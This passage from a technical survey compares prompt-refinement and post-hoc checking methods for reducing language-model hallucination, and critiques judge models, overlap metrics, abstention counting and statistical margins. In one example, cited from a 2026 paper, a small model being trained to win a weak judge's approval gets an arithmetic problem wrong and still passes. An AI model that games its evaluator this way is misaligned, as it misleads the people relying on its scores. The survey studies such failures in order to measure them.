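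In one case, a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy lost its mention of the operation. The answer from another agent, DR Tulu, then shifted toward patients coughing up blood. A score that counts only unsupported claims would miss this kind of failure.

An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. In three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports with no sign that the agent had noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the query was especially unclear, so this isn't good evidence against stating them. A stated assumption can help the user spot a mistake.

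For "explain how GAM is traind", MPR guesses that "GAM" means "GAN", although Shim and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would help it capture intent. CLAM would ask the user to clarify if its model detected the ambiguity. MixAlign's response would depend on what it retrieved. If the data covered both generalized additive models and generative adversarial networks, it could ask which one the user meant. If a search for "GAM" returned only the statistical method, it probably wouldn't ask, even if the user had mistyped "GAN".

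Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how confident the system is and how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose 80% of people who type "GAM" in this request mean "GAN". Always guessing "GAN" gives 20 users in 100 an explanation of the wrong subject. Asking can prevent all 20 errors but interrupts everyone. If $p$ is the probability that the best guess is right, and a wrong guess is as bad as $L$ interruptions, asking is better when

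$$(1-p)L > 1$$

If a wrong guess is as bad as ten interruptions, the system should ask unless it is at least 90% sure, so here it should ask. This assumes the user can answer. A student who only half remembers the term might need a short description of each option.

### Which evidence a method adds, and when

The labels "refinement" and "post-hoc" hide a difference that matters at least as much as timing, which is where a method gets its information.

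| Method | What it adds | Source | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR | Corrections and background | A small model's memory | Before the answer |
| CLAM | The user's meaning | The user | Before the answer |
| MixAlign | The row that fits the question | A database, the model's matching and the user | Before the answer |
| CoVe | Answers to verification questions | The same model's memory | After a draft |
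| RARR | Passages about the draft's claims | The web | After a draft |
| MECV | Passages about the draft's claims | The source article, Wikipedia and the web | After a draft |

The source of the added information limits which errors a method can fix. A web page can supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it can't show what a particular user meant by "GAM". If the system gets information before the model answers, that information can shape the whole answer, but the system has to choose it without knowing which mistakes the model will make. Waiting for a draft lets the system target a specific false claim, though other parts of the draft may already depend on that claim, as in the example of Homer Simpson's fingers.

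MPR and MixAlign both act before the answer, but MixAlign can draw on a database and the user, while MPR relies on a small model's memory. The MPR paper presents MixAlign's Hallucination Index of 0.19, against 0.18 for MPR, as a result for a post-hoc method. Since neither method is post-hoc, their scores can't show whether refining a prompt works better than checking an answer. The paper also doesn't explain who answered MixAlign's clarifying questions, which matters because MixAlign did much worse without a user.

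## What did the direct comparisons of refinement and checking find?

The most direct comparisons of prompt refinement with post-hoc checking come from the Korea University group that developed Curative Prompt Refinement (CPR) and Multi-stage Prompt Refinement (MPR). In their tests, CPR beat SelfCheckGPT on badly malformed prompts but had a slightly higher Hallucination Index (HI) on mildly malformed ones, and MPR narrowly beat four other methods. The CPR result is plausible, but the MPR ranking is unreliable because the paper's scores for MPR differ from each other by far more than the gaps between the methods. Independent studies have compared related methods, mostly on programming tasks, and found no overall winner.

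### CPR against SelfCheckGPT

Shim and colleagues classed ill-formed search queries with well-formedness scores below 0.2 as highly ill-formed and those with scores above 0.2 as mildly ill-formed. With five raters and an upper limit of 0.5, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Taken literally, these cutoffs mean that no rater accepted the highly ill-formed queries, two accepted each mildly ill-formed query, and queries that only one rater accepted belong to neither group.

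| Prompts | Method | HI | CQS | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill-formed | SelfCheckGPT | 0.19 | 0.58 | 71% |
| | CPR with Gemma | 0.23 | 0.42 | 61% |
| | CPR with Llama-2 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 68% |
| Badly formed | SelfCheckGPT | 0.37 | 0.42 | 51% |
| | CPR with Gemma | 0.29 | 0.48 | 61% |
| | CPR with Llama-2 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 69% |

On the mild prompts, SelfCheckGPT has the lowest HI and the highest win rate, although CPR with Llama-2 has a better Content Quality Score (CQS). On the badly formed prompts, both versions of CPR beat SelfCheckGPT on every measure. SelfCheckGPT's HI is nearly twice as high on the badly formed prompts as on the mild ones, while the HI of CPR with Llama-2 is only 0.02 higher.

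This pattern makes sense because SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the prompt as the user typed it. If the model misreads a garbled prompt the same way every time, the samples agree and the check finds nothing. If it misreads the prompt in several ways, the samples disagree, but this doesn't show what the user meant. A refiner might remove the cause of the error by fixing the garbled wording before the model answers.

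The description of the experiment is unclear about Gemma's role, though. It lists Llama-2 as SelfCheckGPT's target model, then both Gemma and Llama-2 as target models, and then Gemma as CPR's refiner. The Llama-2 rows are the safer comparison, because if Gemma wrote the answers in the "CPR with Gemma" rows, those rows compare a model of 2 billion parameters with SelfCheckGPT's model of 7 billion.

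Those rows don't fit CPR's main results well, either. With Llama-2 as the target, the main table gives CPR an HI of 0.17 when Gemma refined the prompts and 0.13 when Llama-2 did, with win rates of 84% and 92%. Those rows have an HI of 0.21 to 0.23 and a win rate of 68% to 69%. Queries outside both groups would have to do much better than those in either group to explain the difference. The paper doesn't report the number of queries per group or margins of error, so the gap of 0.02 on mild prompts may be chance, though the gap of 0.14 on badly formed prompts is less likely to be.

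### MPR against four other methods

For MPR, Shim and colleagues inserted errors into questions from SQuAD. Llama-3.2 was the refiner.

| Method | HI | CQS | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR | 0.18 | 0.81 | 91% |
| MixAlign | 0.19 | 0.79 | 88% |
| DRESS | 0.20 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Chain-of-verification (CoVe) | 0.21 | 0.77 | 86% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.22 | 0.76 | 85% |

MPR comes first on all three measures in the table, although the paper's text describes DRESS and MixAlign as comparable or slightly better in some cases.

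The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report the number of questions. Suppose the HI scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3. With a different set of 500 questions for each method, the difference between two methods would have a margin of error of about 0.037, almost as large as the gap between MPR and SelfCheckGPT. Confirming MPR's lead of 0.01 over MixAlign would take nearly 7,000 questions per method. Using the same questions for every method would reduce both the margin of error and the number of questions needed, but some uncertainty would remain.

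### Two of the four methods are not checkers

Shim and colleagues describe all four methods they compare with their own as post-hoc, but MixAlign clarifies the question before the model answers. It is also an odd choice for this test because it works with tables and a user's answers, while SQuAD has text passages and no user.

DRESS fits even less well, because it is a different target model and not a procedure for checking another model's text. Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) built it to read both images and text, and trained it on other language models' critiques of its responses and suggestions for improving them. This training also taught it to respond to feedback in a conversation. SQuAD contains no images, so the test didn't use the ability to read images that DRESS was built for.

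Shim and colleagues may have adapted the DRESS feedback method to a text model, but they don't describe doing so. Without that description, the HI of 0.20 is not evidence about checking, so SelfCheckGPT and CoVe are the only post-hoc methods left to compare.

### A test that suits MPR

The researchers damaged the SQuAD questions in three stages, introducing the faults that MPR's small models learned to repair. They first added punctuation and capitalization errors, then added misspellings and grammatical mistakes, and finally altered technical terms, for example by changing "BERT" to "VERT" or "GAN" to "GAM".

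SelfCheckGPT and CoVe don't repair prompts, so the test gives MPR a large advantage. It can show that MPR undoes familiar kinds of damage, but not that refinement works better than checking on ordinary questions. The CPR comparison is fairer in this respect because its queries came from real users.

The results also depend on how the researchers ran the checkers. SelfCheckGPT produces a score for each sentence, and neither paper explains how the researchers used those scores to improve the answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, deleting the flagged ones left much less false text than regenerating them. A system could also abstain whenever the samples disagree. An abstention contains no false statement, so a judge might give it an HI of zero and a poor CQS. The choice between deleting, regenerating and abstaining could easily change SelfCheckGPT's HI by more than the 0.04 that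 separates it from MPR.

It's also possible that the judge scored SelfCheckGPT's original answers without any correction. SelfCheckGPT's 85% win rate makes this unlikely in the MPR test. But in the CPR test, its win rate on badly formed prompts was 51%, about what unchanged answers would get.

CoVe revises its answers, but its variants differ considerably in how well they work, and the MPR paper doesn't identify the one it used.

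### MPR's scores change from table to table

The MPR paper contains three sets of results with Llama-3.2 as the refiner that bear on this comparison.

| Experiment | HI without refinement | HI with MPR |
|---|---|---|
| Main test on SQuAD | 0.76 | 0.32, 0.43 and 0.52 at low, medium and high damage |
| Comparison with other methods | Not given | 0.18 |
| Ablation | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The main test and the comparison used the same dataset, refiner and judge model, and both used damaged prompts. No mixture of the main test's three damage levels could produce the comparison's average of 0.18, since the lowest score in the main test is 0.32. The other measures also conflict, with MPR's CQS at 0.81 in the comparison but 0.50 to 0.74 in the main test, and its win rate at 91% in the comparison but 85% to 89% in the main test.

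MPR's lead over SelfCheckGPT is only 0.04, but its own score varies by at least 0.14 between two experiments that should match. If its best score from the main test replaced the 0.18, MPR would come last, well behind SelfCheckGPT. That comparison wouldn't be fair either, because the other methods might also have scored worse under the conditions of the main test.

Without the missing baseline, we can't tell how much each method helped. If unrefined prompts had an HI of 0.76, all five methods reduced it by between 71% and 76%, and the differences among them hardly matter. If the baseline was 0.30, as in the ablation, the reductions range from 27% for SelfCheckGPT to 40% for MPR.

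In another table, Shim and colleagues illustrate the effect of the inserted errors with HI scores of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.49 for SQuAD prompts at the three levels of damage. The caption says the table compares scores before and after MPR, but it contains only one set. If these scores are for unrefined prompts, they supply the baselines missing from the main test, and MPR would have made the SQuAD answers slightly worse at every level. On GSM8K, it would have raised HI from 0.27 to 0.49 at the low level. If the table's scores are for refined prompts, they don't match the main results. Labeling errors may explain some of these conflicts, but we can't tell from the published numbers which ones are correct.

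### Better instructions against later review

In an independent study, *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of method on software design. They had models turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of objects in a program, their attributes and the relationships between them. A hallucination here might be a class that does not appear in the requirements.

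The researchers used 13 cases from different fields, each with an expert solution, and three models based on Qwen3. They tested three conditions:

- A plain prompt asked for the diagram.
- A constrained prompt also told the model to justify each class with a quotation from the requirements, avoid unsupported relationships and reread the requirements before finishing.
- A review followed the constrained prompt. The model compared its diagram code with its earlier reasoning and looked for omissions, inventions and contradictions.

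The scores below are average F1 percentages. They fall both when a diagram contains unsupported elements and when it leaves out required ones.

| Model | Plain prompt | Constraints | Constraints and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |

The constraints raised the average score across the three models by 4.0 points. Adding the review reduced that gain to 3.5 points, since it lowered the score for two models and raised it for one. The evidence for each model is limited because there were only 13 cases. Three of the six improvements over the plain prompt remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, two from the constraints alone and one from the constraints with review.

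The constraints, which acted before the answer, did better than the review, but Rahmanian and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to timing. The review looked for a different kind of error: it tested whether the diagram matched the model's reasoning, so a diagram that copied a mistake in the reasoning would pass. The researchers also never ran the review without the constraints, which may already have prevented many of the errors that a review could have caught.

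The review may have had little to correct. Mismatches between reasoning and diagram made up 48% of the errors that the researchers found by hand in DeepSeek-R1's output, but only 6% of those they found in the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. They didn't report the share for the three models in this experiment.

The constrained prompt also combines refinement with checking, because it tells the model to reread the requirements before it finishes generating. The researchers left the requirements themselves unchanged, so the study shows the value of better instructions but doesn't test whether repairing a faulty prompt helps.

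A smaller experiment shows that rewriting a request can lose part of it. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, asked GPT-5 to plan a software project. One method first reduced the prompt to a list of facts and then wrote the plan from that list alone. The judge, also GPT-5, rated this plan better than an ordinary answer in 34 of 100 runs and worse in 41. The list had often dropped requirements such as monitoring and documentation, a clear case of intent drift. When the researchers passed on the original prompt along with the list, the judge rated the method's plan better in 8 of 10 runs.

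In a form of checking also tested on the same task, the model wrote a draft, named exactly three flaws in it and revised it. The revision beat the first draft in all 10 runs. The difference between 10 wins and 8 is too small to rank the methods, especially since every run used the same prompt and GPT-5 was judging its own work.

Freeman and colleagues also added a glossary of technical abbreviations to a question about a building's ventilation system, and the judge preferred the result in 77 of 100 runs. With a glossary, a refiner doesn't have to guess what a term like "GAM" means, but someone must have written one for the right field. The 77% can't be compared with the results for self-critique because the tasks were different.

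### Retrieved package names against self-review

Programming offers a more objective test. Code models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and a program can check each name against an official list. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) ran this check for the programming language Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave models 2,794 coding tasks and tried two ways to reduce made-up package names.

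Retrieval added the names and descriptions of five relevant crates to the prompt, along with a list of Rust's built-in features. In self-refinement, the model checked the crate names in its own answer and regenerated the answer up to three times if it judged that one was invented. The table gives the percentage of crate names that were false.

| Model | No mitigation | Retrieval | Self-refinement |
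|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| OpenCoder | 19.3 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.1 | 20.4 | 17.8 |

Self-refinement did better than retrieval with all three models, even though retrieval supplied real names and self-refinement had the model check names from memory. However, the self-refinement prompt also told the model how to refer to Rust's built-in features, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than the check. Zheng and colleagues class both methods as pre-processing, although self-refinement reviews a finished answer. MPR's comparison has the opposite problem, because it groups MixAlign, which works before generation, with the post-hoc methods.

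The measurement is imperfect even with the official list. Five of the ten most common "hallucinated" names are real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset", probably because the program that extracted the names misread tab characters. Neither method could correct such errors, so both may have removed a larger share of the real hallucinations than the table suggests.

*PackMonitor* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Python, using five open models and a list of 706,618 real packages. Retrieval again added package information to the prompt, and self-refinement checked and revised the installation commands in the answer. These totals sum the published counts for all five models.

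| | No mitigation | Retrieval | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages recommended | 7,006 | 7,467 | 5,963 |
| Packages that don't exist | 429 | 387 | 284 |
| Packages that exist | 6,577 | 7,080 | 5,679 |
| Share that don't exist | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

With self-refinement, the models recommended 34% fewer false packages but also 14% fewer real ones. With retrieval, they recommended 10% fewer false packages and 8% more real ones. About half of the real packages lost under self-refinement came from one model, CodeLlama, which recommended half as many packages as before. Some of the lost real packages may have been wrong for the task.

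The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of retrieval and self-refinement. With DeepSeek-Coder, retrieval gave a lower percentage of false packages than self-refinement (5.8% against 7.6%), but a higher percentage of responses with at least one false package (10.1% against 8.2%). Retrieval led to more false packages, 132 against 113, but their percentage was lower because the model recommended many more packages in total.

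*PackMonitor* introduces a third approach, which beat both refinement and checking. While the model is writing an installation command, the system blocks any token that would lead to a name outside the official list. This reduced false names to zero for all five models. It works because the list of valid names is complete, which is rarely possible for answers to open questions.

### Repairing a damaged instruction against voting

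The package experiments used understandable requests, so they don't show what happens when the prompt is faulty. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, came closer to the conditions of the MPR test. They tested Llama 3 and Flan-T5 with damaged instructions for three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Some instructions contained misspellings, such as "clahsify" for "classify", and others had whole words replaced.

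In the simplest repair method, the model corrected the instruction once and then followed it. The voting method generated several corrected versions, answered using each one and returned the most common answer. The table gives the average loss of accuracy compared with the undamaged instruction.

| Method | Character errors | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One repair | 1.6% | 13.0% |
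| Several repairs and a vote | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Repeated repair by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Choosing words by low perplexity | 11.0% | 18.2% |

For character errors, a single repair worked better than a vote. For replaced words, the two methods did equally well, but each recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Fine-tuning helped most with replaced words. However, the fine-tuned model, like MPR, had trained on damaged and clean versions of text that may have resembled the test.

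Choosing words by low perplexity made the damage worse. CPR and MPR use perplexity to rank descriptions, not to correct words, so this result doesn't test them directly, but it is further evidence that predictable wording can be wrong.

The voting method includes repair, so the experiment doesn't compare refinement with checking alone. It shows that when the fault is in the prompt's wording, voting among answers doesn't improve on a good correction. Agrawal and colleagues scored the answers against known labels, which avoids the problems of a judge model, but answering with the wrong label isn't quite the same as hallucinating.

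### Which conclusions survive?

The published results don't support the claim that MPR outperforms other methods. MPR's scores can't show whether it beats SelfCheckGPT or CoVe, and the results for MixAlign and DRESS don't concern checking.

CPR's result supports a weaker conclusion, that refinement helps more when the prompt is badly formed. The classification experiment also suggests this, as does the earlier finding by Huang, Chen and colleagues that putting missing instructions in the first prompt worked much better than supplying them as feedback. The conclusion is still tentative for hallucination, because only the CPR test measured it, and that test has serious gaps.

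When the request is already clear, self-review can remove errors that extra context in the prompt does not. Across the two package studies, self-review produced a lower share of false names than retrieval for seven of the eight models. The Python results show that a lower error rate can come with fewer useful recommendations, so a comparison needs to count both. These results also cover only one way of adding retrieved names to a prompt, so they provide little evidence about correcting a user's spelling or asking what an ambiguous term means.

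None of the experiments shows that intervening before the answer is inherently better or worse than intervening afterwards, because in every study the methods also differed in the information they used, the errors they targeted or the instructions they gave the model. A test of timing alone would give the same model the same information, before the answer in one condition and after a draft in the other.

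## What do the scores in these comparisons measure?

The comparisons of Multi-stage Prompt Refinement (MPR) with other methods use the Hallucination Index (HI), the Content Quality Score (CQS) and the win rate. All three are based on a judge model's opinion, and the MPR paper doesn't mention giving the judge any correct answers. A lower HI could therefore mean that the answers contain fewer false statements, or that the judge, GPT-3.5, finds them more convincing. Experiments that check answers against known facts provide stronger evidence, but their results still depend on how they treat abstentions and how many questions they include.

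### Ratings without an answer key

Three of the four datasets that Shim and colleagues used to test MPR come with reference answers: a number for each GSM8K problem, a phrase from the passage for SQuAD, and text from Wikipedia for Natural Questions. The fourth, a set of search queries, has none. If the judge didn't receive the references, it had to rely on its training to check facts, so it could reliably catch errors only on subjects that its training covered well. The paper also doesn't compare the ratings with human judgments.

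It is also unclear which version of the prompt the judge read. Suppose a refiner changes "GAM" to "GAN" and the target model explains generative adversarial networks. The judge could give this answer perfect scores for both HI and CQS if it read the refined prompt, but might notice the mismatch if it read the original.

Judges can accept fluent answers even when a simple calculation would expose the error. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville City has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice Roseville City's population, or 12,000. A small model calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, did not double it, and answered 1,550. A weak judge accepted this answer, though a program that compared it with 12,000 would have caught the error. The model was being trained to win the judge's approval, so such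 failures are probably rarer in ordinary use.

### How well judges detect errors

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier tests of judge models. On JudgeBench, which pairs a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question, GPT-4o picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. In another test, researchers planted errors in answers, and judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average.

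Judges are much more accurate when they have a reference answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), 11 of 14 models designed for quick decisions scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench when they had one. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time on short factual questions.

Even a strong recent model can misjudge answers when it has no answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested Claude Opus as a judge on questions about solar-cell research, and the model rejected about 31% of the correct answers. It rejected 33% when given eight retrieved passages, but many of the questions asked for statistics across a whole body of papers, which eight passages can't supply. Judging SQuAD answers should be easier, so these rates don't carry over to the MPR test.

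A judge's mistakes can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose a judge flags 70% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If $p$ is the real share of false answers, the share that the judge reports is

$$0.7p + 0.2(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge flags 70% of false answers and 20% of true ones. If a method halves the share of answers that are false, from 40% to 20%, the share the judge flags falls only from 40% to 30%. Suppose another method leaves 40% of answers false but makes those answers more fluent, so the judge flags only half of them. The flagged share still falls to 32%, although the answers are no more accurate.

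*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate. To compare prompt refinement with answer checking, researchers would have to measure those rates separately for each method, since a judge may make more mistakes on one method's answers than on the other's. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that judges tend to be better at recognizing correct answers than incorrect ones.

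### "Unsupported" and "false" give different results

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers to short factual questions and had a person label each one. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or included a specific false detail. For example, if the reference answer for the capital of France is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false. "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is an acceptable answer about the color of the sky.

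The researchers then gave several judges two instructions. One defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. The other was to flag only contradictions and false details. The table shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover answers from three models.

| Judge | Flag unsupported claims | Flag only false claims |
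|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

For comparison, two people who independently labeled 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81. With the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 accurate answers from one model. These flags were consistent with the instruction, because a short reference such as "Paris" doesn't support any added detail, true or not. In a separate check, removing the extra details from answers cut the false alarm rate from 53% to 23%.

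This affects the results for POaaS, the method that edits prompts selectively. Its judge, GPT-5, had to label an answer as hallucinated if it introduced "unsupported or contradicted facts", which is close to the stricter instruction. This rule is reasonable when a dataset supplies full evidence. When a question has only a short reference, the rule could penalize true details that the model included because of the added background, and so hide a real improvement.

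### Length, familiarity and self-preference

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to truth. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) cites Zheng et al. (2023) on the effect of the order in which a judge reads two answers, and Dubois et al. (2024) on the effect of their length. Length is a particular concern for MPR because the background it adds to the prompt may lead to longer answers. The MPR paper doesn't report answer lengths, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from length.

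A judge's familiarity with the subject can also affect its grading, even when it has an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the new references. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person, about whom the judge presumably had firmer beliefs. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, which is reassuring for POaaS. The study didn't include GPT-3.5, which is older than all 13 judges it tested.

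A preference for the familiar would favor a refiner that replaces rare terms with common ones, even when the user meant the rare term.

Judges also tend to favor their own output, a bias that *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* discusses. Researchers can use a small set of human labels to correct many judge ratings, but the paper proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no such correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed. This limit is relevant to Curative Prompt Refinement (CPR), MPR's predecessor, in which GPT-3 judged answers from the newer GPT-3.5.

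### A high win rate can hide new errors

A win rate doesn't show why the judge preferred an answer or by how much. A typical prompt for such comparisons, which *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces, lists six criteria for the judge: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of the six, and several of the others reward longer answers. The MPR paper doesn't give the wording of its own judging prompt.

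Suppose a refiner makes 90 of 100 answers slightly clearer and adds a false statement to the other ten, all of which were true before. If the judge detects every change, the refiner's win rate is 90%, even though it has created ten hallucinations. Another method corrects 30 false answers and leaves the other 70 unchanged in quality. If the judge chooses at random between equally good answers, this method's win rate is about 65%, so anyone choosing by win rate would pick the refiner.

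QueryBandits is a real example: its win rate of 87.5% went with a rise in accuracy of only 8.5 points.

Answer order and ties can also change a win rate. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a method whose answers always come first gets a 60% win rate without being any better. The prompt in *TrustJudge* includes an instruction to ignore order, but running each comparison in both orders is safer. The prompt also allows ties, which researchers can count as half a win, count as losses or leave out. The MPR paper doesn't explain how it handled order or ties.

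### Text-overlap scores measure wording

The MPR paper applies BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR only to the refiner's rewritten prompts, before the target model answers. BLEU mainly measures how much of the rewrite also appears in the reference, and ROUGE how much of the reference appears in the rewrite. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. All three scores are calculated by formula, although the caption of the paper's results table describes GPT-3.5-turbo as the primary judge. Higher scores show that fine-tuning made the rewrites more like the references, but they do not measure whether the target model's answers were true.

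These scores would be a poor test of truth even if researchers applied them to the answers. If the reference is "Congress adopted the Declaration on July 4 1776", the false sentence "Congress adopted the Declaration on July 4 1786" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, while the true sentence "Delegates approved it on 4 July 1776" shares only four of its seven.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels on 200 answers. Agreement with the labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose a sample with many disagreements between ROUGE and the judge. Valjakka and colleagues didn't select their examples this way, and in their data ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47 against human labels. That is higher than GPT-5.4's kappa with the stricter instruction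 and well below its kappa with the other one.

Cho and colleagues found a similar weakness when they designed the reward for QueryBandits. They used 100 answers with human labels to test different mixtures of a judge's score and two measures of overlap. A reward of BLEU alone matched the human labels least well.

The choice of scorer can even reverse a ranking. *The Illusion of Progress* tested hallucination detectors on answers from Mistral-7B, using first ROUGE and then the judge to decide which answers were wrong. The table shows AUROC on one set of questions, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

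| Detector | ROUGE decides | Judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, a measure of the model's internal activity | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. Perplexity, which CPR and MPR use to rank their descriptions, falls almost to chance level. The paper reports this fall as 45.9%, but that figure is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the fall is about 31%.

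Other automatic metrics have similar problems. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found weak or no correlation between hallucination metrics on two datasets. One metric, UniEval, appeared to do well on some data only because it classified nearly everything as a hallucination. GPT-4 and a combination of metrics did best, which supports using a capable judge rather than a text-overlap score.

### Scores that depend on evidence

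The simplest alternative is exact match, where a program extracts a short answer and compares it with the known one. In the POaaS experiments, the program extracted the last number in each GSM8K answer. Fluency and length don't affect this comparison. But the program also marks abstentions as wrong, doesn't check the reasoning for false statements, and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. The POaaS experiments limited each answer to 512 tokens, so some long calculations may have failed because they were cut off.

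Long answers need a different measure, such as FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which splits a text into small factual claims and gives the percentage that a source supports. It counts errors directly, but a true claim that the source omits counts as unsupported, and a model can raise its score by leaving things out. A biography that makes only one claim scores 100% if the source supports it. Chain-of-verification (CoVe) results therefore need the number of supported facts as well as the percentage.

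Checking claims separately also makes a score more sensitive to small errors. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 correct answers and made four versions of each with increasingly serious errors. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4 to August 5, and by the last version the United States had gained independence from Spain. Scores should fall with each version, and Kendall's tau is −1 when they always do. Llama-3.3-70B had a tau of −0.86 as an ordinary judge with a reference answer. When the same model only split the text into claims and a small classifier checked them, tau was −0.94. The comparison covers open judges with up to 70 billion parameters, so the gap could be smaller for the strongest current models.

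Shim and colleagues include a "FActScore" column in their POaaS results, but they used only the biography prompts from that dataset and had GPT-5 label each whole answer as hallucinated or not, instead of scoring its claims individually. If every claim in a biography has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a biography with 30 claims has only a 21% chance of containing no errors. The small model's score of 22% therefore can't be compared with the FActScore of 71% in the CoVe experiment. A single label can also miss progress, since an answer that goes from ten false claims to one is still labelled hallucinated.

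POaaS's judge did have an important advantage over MPR's, because its prompt included evidence and a reference answer when the dataset supplied them. References are most useful when a question has one correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that they can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. A judge given a human-written summary instead of the article did no better at finding errors in other summaries than a judge given neither. It also marked correct sentences as errors because the reference summary didn't mention what they said.

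### How to count abstentions

Suppose two systems receive the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 30 wrong. System B answers 40, gets 8 wrong and abstains on the other 60.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 32 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 60 |
| Errors per question | 30% | 8% |
| Errors per attempt | 30% | 20% |

B makes almost three quarters fewer errors per question than A, but only a third fewer per attempt. It also gives fewer than half as many correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $L$ points, A scores $70-30L$ and B scores $32-8L$. A is better when $L$ is below about 1.7, and B is better above that. A hospital could therefore reasonably choose a different system from a pub quiz, where wrong answers do less harm.

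B's lower error rate per attempt doesn't prove that it answers more accurately than A, either, because it may have attempted only the easiest questions. Researchers could check this by counting A's errors on the 40 questions that B attempted. If A also got eight of those wrong, B's entire advantage comes from abstaining.

Published studies differ in how they label abstentions. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as free of hallucination. A has 30 hallucinations under either rule, but B has 68 under the first and eight under the second. The instructions for POaaS's judge don't mention abstentions, and the MPR paper doesn't explain how its judge rated them.

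Reporting only wrong answers can make a method look like a nearly complete solution to hallucination when the model is also refusing more questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models using a judge without reference answers. As the judge became stricter, one model's rate of wrong answers fell from 31% to 2%, but it also refused more often.

### Is a gain of two points on 500 questions real?

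With POaaS, the smaller Llama model's score on HaluEval, one of the factuality tests, rose from 68.2% to 70.2%. On 500 questions, that is 351 acceptable answers instead of 341. A different set of 500 questions would give slightly different scores, so the difference has a margin of error. If the two runs had used separate, randomly chosen questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.682 \times 0.318}{500} + \frac{0.702 \times 0.298}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

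The 95% margin is about twice this, or 5.7 points, so the real effect could be anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 7.7. If the runs used separate questions, a two-point difference would need about 4,100 questions per run to be statistically significant.

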